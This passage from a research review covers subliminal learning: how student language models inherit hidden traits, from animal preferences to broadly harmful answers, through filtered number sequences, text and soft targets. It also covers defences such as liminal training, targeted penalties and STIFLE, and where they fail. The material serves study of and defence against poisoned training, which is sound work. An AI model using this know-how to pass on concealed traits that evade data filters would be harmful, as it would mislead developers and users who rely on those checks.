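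These results also test the steering-vector theory. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on labelled examples of each task. On the random network, the vector matched the student's $R^2$ of 0.39. But when they added 0.5 to every input, so that the inputs fell between the whole numbers used in training, the vector's $R^2$ dropped to 0.11 and the student's only to 0.29. On letter counting, the vector got 48.8% right. For counts above ten, which the teacher's training had not included, it got none right, while the better student got 11.1%.

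The vector acted at one layer and only on the last token of the prompt, so a more flexible one might have done better. Even so, the students had learned something that this vector, trained directly on the task, couldn't reproduce. No system prompt came close either, and the best one scored 29.8% on letter counting.

### Countermeasures

Some simple precautions don't work well. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, trained students on a biased teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems. Rewording the requests in the data often left the preference in place. Freezing the early layers only partly reduced it, and freezing more layers made the student worse at mathematics. Stopping training once the loss levelled off didn't prevent it.

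Their own method, liminal training, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first of three epochs and then falls steadily to zero. The penalty uses a temperature of 2 and the usual factor of $T^2$, so it is also a form of distillation. The student learns from the biased teacher's text and from the soft targets of its original version at the same time.

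Averaged over five models, ordinary training on number sequences raised the probability of the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points, and liminal training raised it by 0.2. On the mathematics data, the probability rose by 3.3 points with ordinary training and 0.9 with liminal training, while accuracy improved by 23.0 and 22.2 points respectively. The penalty reduced the accuracy gain much more for Llama 3 8B, by 7.3 points. A penalty applied only near the end of training worked worse than one applied at the start.

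Liu and colleagues penalise only movement towards a particular trait. They monitor the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, combine them into a single number $c$ that measures the student's drift towards the trait, and add

$$\lambda\big[\max(0,\, c-\tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\, \tau_{\text{low}}-c)^2\big]$$

to the loss. As long as the drift stays between the two limits, training proceeds as usual.

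| Model and trait | Before training | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, owl | 1.1% | 30.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen, dog | 10.3% | 28.9% | 13.6% |
| Qwen, whale | 0.6% | 48.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0% | 29.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama, owl | 1.0% | 17.8% | 0.6% |

The targeted penalty lowered Qwen's accuracy on the number task by at most 0.14 points, but it lowered Llama's by around four points in the animal-preference experiments. To suppress malicious answers equally well in Qwen, a general KL penalty had to be strong enough to lower accuracy by about 12 points. However, the targeted penalty works only against a trait that the developer already knows about.

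This limitation applies to the targeted penalty above and to inoculation prompting, which adds the teacher's system prompt to the student's training examples. Egan and colleagues say it applies to all existing defences, but liminal training is an exception because it restrains every change in the student's predictions.

Their own method, STIFLE, looks for an unknown trait by comparing several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a separate copy of the student on each dataset and record the change in its weights, $\Delta_j$. The trait should appear in every change to about the same extent, while useful skills should vary from task to task. With $\bar\Delta$ for the average change and $S$ for the covariance of the changes, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

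$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Suppose four changes have trait components of 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and skill components of 2, 2, 6 and 6. The trait averages 1 and the skill averages 4, so the average change is mostly skill. Their variances are 0.01 and 4, and the two components are uncorrelated. Dividing each component's average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

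Egan and colleagues tested this on ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of names or minerals, and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the student's weights. When they set the strength of removal correctly, the animal preference disappeared and performance on the task stayed about the same. When they amplified the direction instead, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which could help a developer identify the trait.

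The method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so the developer has to check what that direction does. The tests used only Qwen2.5-7B with rank-8 LoRA, and the teacher had the same system prompt for every task, which makes the trait about as consistent across datasets as it could be. A trait that the teacher shows only in certain situations would be harder to find.

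## Soft and hard targets compared in trait transfer

In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a student learned part of an unfamiliar function from its teacher's probabilities but nothing from sampled tokens. Preferences are easier to pass on, since students can acquire them from sampled numbers. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Angela Tang, Vishesh Anand and Gonçalo Paulo tested how preferences pass through soft and hard targets, and whether the teacher and student must be the same model.

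Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, and variants of it trained from different random starting weights or on the training text in a different order. These models only continue text and were not trained as chatbots. The researchers measured a model's preference for an animal as the average probability it assigned to the animal's name after 50 openings such as "The animal I admire most is the".

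In the hard-label design, the teacher trains on 50 similar sentences that all end with the same animal. It then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter keeps only well-formed continuations, and the student trains on 10,000 of them. A control student trains on numbers from the original model.

In the soft-label design, the teacher trains on about 8,000 invented documents that mention in passing how much people love bears. The student reads the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document, writes up to 128 more, and learns to match the teacher's full distribution at each position (on-policy distillation with reverse KL). The researchers discard any continuation that mentions an animal. Control students learn from a teacher trained on similar documents without animals.

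### Numbers passed between different models

For each pair of models, the researchers typically combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 settings for training the student. They then counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control for that pair.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
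| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely put more than about 2% of the students in the fourth row above every control, so transfer between these models is real. The effect is usually tiny, since even the successful students gained a median of only 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text. Students based on OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model from another family, barely got worse at this. When teacher and student had different starting weights and different training text, 37% of the OLMo-1B students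 beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

(The researchers had to retrain some Pythia models for this comparison. They discovered that three released variants, supposedly with different starting weights, had exactly the original model's weights at the first training step and only drifted away from it later.)

The researchers also tested whether number frequencies alone can pass on a preference. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's continuations, then took lists written by the original model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. These artificial lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the real ones across four animals and three Pythia variants, and 5% to 36% as much in four OLMo models. When the researchers reassigned the frequencies among numbers of the same length, transfer fell to near the control level in five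 of six comparisons, so transfer depends on which numbers are common.

These Pythia teachers had learned to stop early and wrote an average of only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per answer, so shuffling the numbers within an answer could change almost nothing. This helps explain why the Pythia results seem to contradict earlier experiments in which shuffling the teacher's numbers destroyed most of the signal. The artificial lists had about ten numbers each, which gave their students many more draws from the teacher's frequencies. For dogs and Pythia-160M, the lists retained 62% of the transfer when they had about ten numbers, but only 29% when they had one. The strong OLMo teachers also mostly wrote one number per answer, so most of their signal was probably in how that number depended on the prompt.

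### Soft targets and different models

With soft targets, building the teacher and student from the same model made no visible difference to trait transfer. The researchers tested all 100 teacher-student pairings of ten Pythia-160M variants, for both bears and lions, and every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did.

The preference for bears also passed between models of different sizes or families in 26 of 30 pairs. The models included Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and small Qwen models from two generations. In 13 of the 30 pairs, a teacher built from a different model passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own model. The strength of the teacher's preference doesn't fully explain this, because in five of those 13 pairs the teacher built from the different model had the weaker preference.

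In all four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion parameters. But when Pythia-160M was the teacher, it passed the preference to every larger Pythia model about as well as to itself. Transfer through numbers was also often stronger in one direction than the other, even between models of the same size.

The researchers examined this asymmetry using copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining. They fitted the amount of transfer through numbers from a teacher at stage $t$ to a student at stage $s$ as

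$$M_{ts} \approx a_t\,b_s + c\,e^{-|t-s|/L}$$

Here $a_t$ measures how well the teacher passes on a preference, $b_s$ measures how readily the student picks one up, and the last term allows for extra transfer between nearby stages. Suppose one copy has a teacher factor of 0.8 and a student factor of 0.2, while another has 0.5 and 0.6. Without the last term, transfer from the first copy to the second is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, while transfer the other way is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The formula explained 95% to 98% of the variation in 13 sets of Pythia experiments and worked well for three of four OLMo models.

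With soft targets, models could pass on the bear preference earlier in pretraining than they could learn it. Teachers from step 2,000 passed it to students from later stages, but later teachers passed almost nothing to a student from step 2,000. Finding no transfer within one model therefore doesn't show that its outputs are harmless to other students.

Soft targets also required less training. After about 5,000 short texts, every student had a stronger preference than its control, with median gains of 9 to 31 points depending on the animal. By comparison, students in the number experiments often went through their 10,000 lists many times. When the soft-label experiment used ordinary documents instead of the student's own text, a few hundred different texts, each used repeatedly, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 different texts.

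But the teachers had learned their preferences in different ways, so the type of target may not be the only reason for the difference. When the invented documents mentioned bears near the beginning rather than the end, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students inherited much less of it. Documents written in the first person made the teacher's preference stronger but the transfer weaker. Soft targets did also work with a teacher trained on preference sentences.

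### Changing only the target

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma-2-9B with a steering vector for an animal added to its activations. The student was the same model and could learn only a steering vector of its own. They trained students on the same number sequences, with either the sampled tokens or the teacher's full distributions as targets, and measured the cosine similarity between the student's vector and the teacher's.

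Training on soft targets recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while training on sampled tokens recovered it much less accurately even from tens of thousands. This is surprising because, with enough data, the two methods gave nearly the same gradient at the start of training.

Their explanation is that some parts of the vector barely affect the numbers. If $\Delta$ is the teacher's vector, the student's first step is roughly proportional to $F\Delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction changes the number probabilities. Suppose the vector has two components, both equal to 1, and that $F$ multiplies one by 1 and the other by 0.01. The first step is then proportional to (1, 0.01) and almost misses the weak component. With soft targets, further training gradually corrects this. With a learning rate of $\eta$, a component that $F$ multiplies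 by $\lambda$ reaches the fraction

$$1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k$$

of its full value after $k$ steps, which approaches 1 even when $\lambda$ is small.

Sampled tokens add noise to the gradient, with a variance of about $\lambda/N$ for $N$ tokens. With 100 tokens, the noise in the weak component has a standard deviation of 0.01. This noise barely changes the overall direction, but it is as large as the weak component's signal. Recovering that component requires dividing signal and noise by 0.01, which gives a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation after this division would be 0.1.

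Training for too long on sampled tokens should therefore make the student worse, and Chen and colleagues found that it did. With 500 sequences, the student's error was lowest after 100 updates and then rose. Each doubling of the data moved the best stopping point later, to 190, 330, 560 and 880 updates. Sampling new answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, so the benefit came from more samples rather than more varied prompts.

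This setting favours soft targets because the student can match its teacher exactly and has only 3,584 numbers to learn. Chen and colleagues haven't shown that the same explanation holds for LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues with a more complicated trait also suggest that sampled tokens require more data. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position in 90,000 number sequences answered 23.5% of such prompts in French and none of those with male names. The version with sampled tokens needed a different kind of teacher and used 4.5 million sequences.

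### Bears in the target but not in the text

Filtering out text that mentions animals doesn't remove animals from the soft targets. Suppose a student writes "The children drew a house", and the teacher gives "bear" a probability of 0.05 while the student gives it 0.001. The text passes the filter, but the soft target still contains the teacher's higher probability for "bear".

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives the gradients of forward and reverse KL and shows that both train the logit of every token, including tokens that never appear in the text. In this example, both would raise the student's probability for "bear", whereas a hard label of "house" would lower it.

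Tang, Anand and Paulo tested how much this matters by training on only the teacher's $K$ most probable tokens, using forward KL. Transfer was strongest with 5 to 30 tokens per position, and stronger than with the full distribution. The experiments with memorised random labels had suggested that dropping small probabilities might reduce leakage, but here it increased transfer. Tokens related to bears appeared in the teacher's top ten more than a hundred times as often as in the original model's, so a short list often still included them. A truncated target also overstates the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, which may have strengthened the effect.

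Keeping fewer tokens also made students worse at predicting ordinary text. For a Pythia-410M student of a Pythia-160M teacher, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 1.7 times its original level with the full distribution and 3.1 times with one token. The researchers excluded all the one-token students in the Pythia-160M experiment because they were too badly damaged.

The researchers then removed 43 tokens, covering the names of ten animals in various spellings, from both models' outputs before computing the loss. With ten tokens per position, transfer within Pythia-160M fell sharply but stayed above the control level. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Transfer of tree and colour preferences within Pythia-160M fell similarly when the researchers removed the corresponding names.

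Most of the transfer through soft targets therefore occurs because the targets give "bear" a higher probability and the student learns to match them. The teacher and student don't need similar weights for this, because "bear" is the same token for both. The remaining transfer, which occurs only within one model, looks more like the digit experiment, in which the student's loss didn't include the digit logits. But the loss here still included words such as "cub", so this transfer may also be partly related to bears.

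### Shared starting weights and LoRA

Soft targets succeeded in 26 of 30 pairs, but this is only weak evidence against the claim that subliminal learning requires shared starting weights. The number experiments are better evidence, because neither the text nor the targets contained information about animals that a student with different weights could obviously use. They show that shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary, at least for small models. Sharing them made transfer much stronger in Pythia, but in OLMo it made no detectable difference unless the models were otherwise the same.

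Larger chat models have also produced negative results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that Qwen students trained on number sequences from OLMo teachers did not pick up the teachers' preferences for cats, dogs or tigers. The students mentioned tigers 8.4% of the time before training and 2.6% after. An effect as small as the one between unrelated Pythia models would be easy to miss in so few runs.

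There is evidence against the claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. When Tang, Anand and Paulo trained all of Pythia-160M's weights with plain stochastic gradient descent, students still acquired preferences for dogs and lions from numbers, though less strongly than with LoRA. With AdamW, full fine-tuning produced no transfer at any of eight learning rates.

The students that acquired a preference in these runs were also badly damaged. Their cross-entropy on ordinary text rose by roughly 1 to 4, so the probability they gave the correct next token typically fell to between a third and a fiftieth of its original value. Better evidence may come from an experiment by Lawrence Feng that the researchers cite. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples did not transfer the preference at any learning rate he tried, but using far more data did.

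### Harmful traits in larger models

Larger models can also acquire harmful traits from either kind of target. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. The teachers gave harmful answers on other subjects too. Students started from the original, well-behaved model and trained on harmless requests.

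One group of students trained on the teacher's text after another model had removed the harmful answers. A second group trained on the teacher's full distributions for the same kind of text. A third group trained on-policy, with the teacher scoring only the tokens the student wrote. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B students, averaged over four teachers. For comparison, 6.7% of the original model's answers were harmful, as were 83.3% of the teachers'.

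| Training method | Trained on varied requests | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's full distributions | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy, one token scored per position | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On the varied requests, the teacher's text alone produced nearly four-fifths as large an increase as its full distributions. This gap is much smaller than the one for the random network, perhaps because many of the requests asked for advice, and slightly bad advice could have passed the filter. Mathematics problems allow fewer such answers, and training on them transferred much less of the trait, although the students trained on six times as many.

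Removing harmful answers from the student's own text didn't prevent the transfer either. Askin and colleagues screened out 15% to 20% of the on-policy answers before each update, and the students became just as harmful from the teacher's scores on the remaining answers.

Students still gave harmful answers when the training text came from a source other than the teacher. When they learned the teacher's distributions for the dataset's own mathematics solutions, 21.8% of their answers were harmful, compared with 28.0% when the teacher wrote the solutions. In another test, with Qwen3-14B, a teacher trained on harmful medical tutoring produced a student that gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time. The rate was 51.7% when the medical model remained the teacher but the text came from a model trained on harmful sports summaries, and 12.8% when the sports model was the teacher and the text came from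 the medical model.
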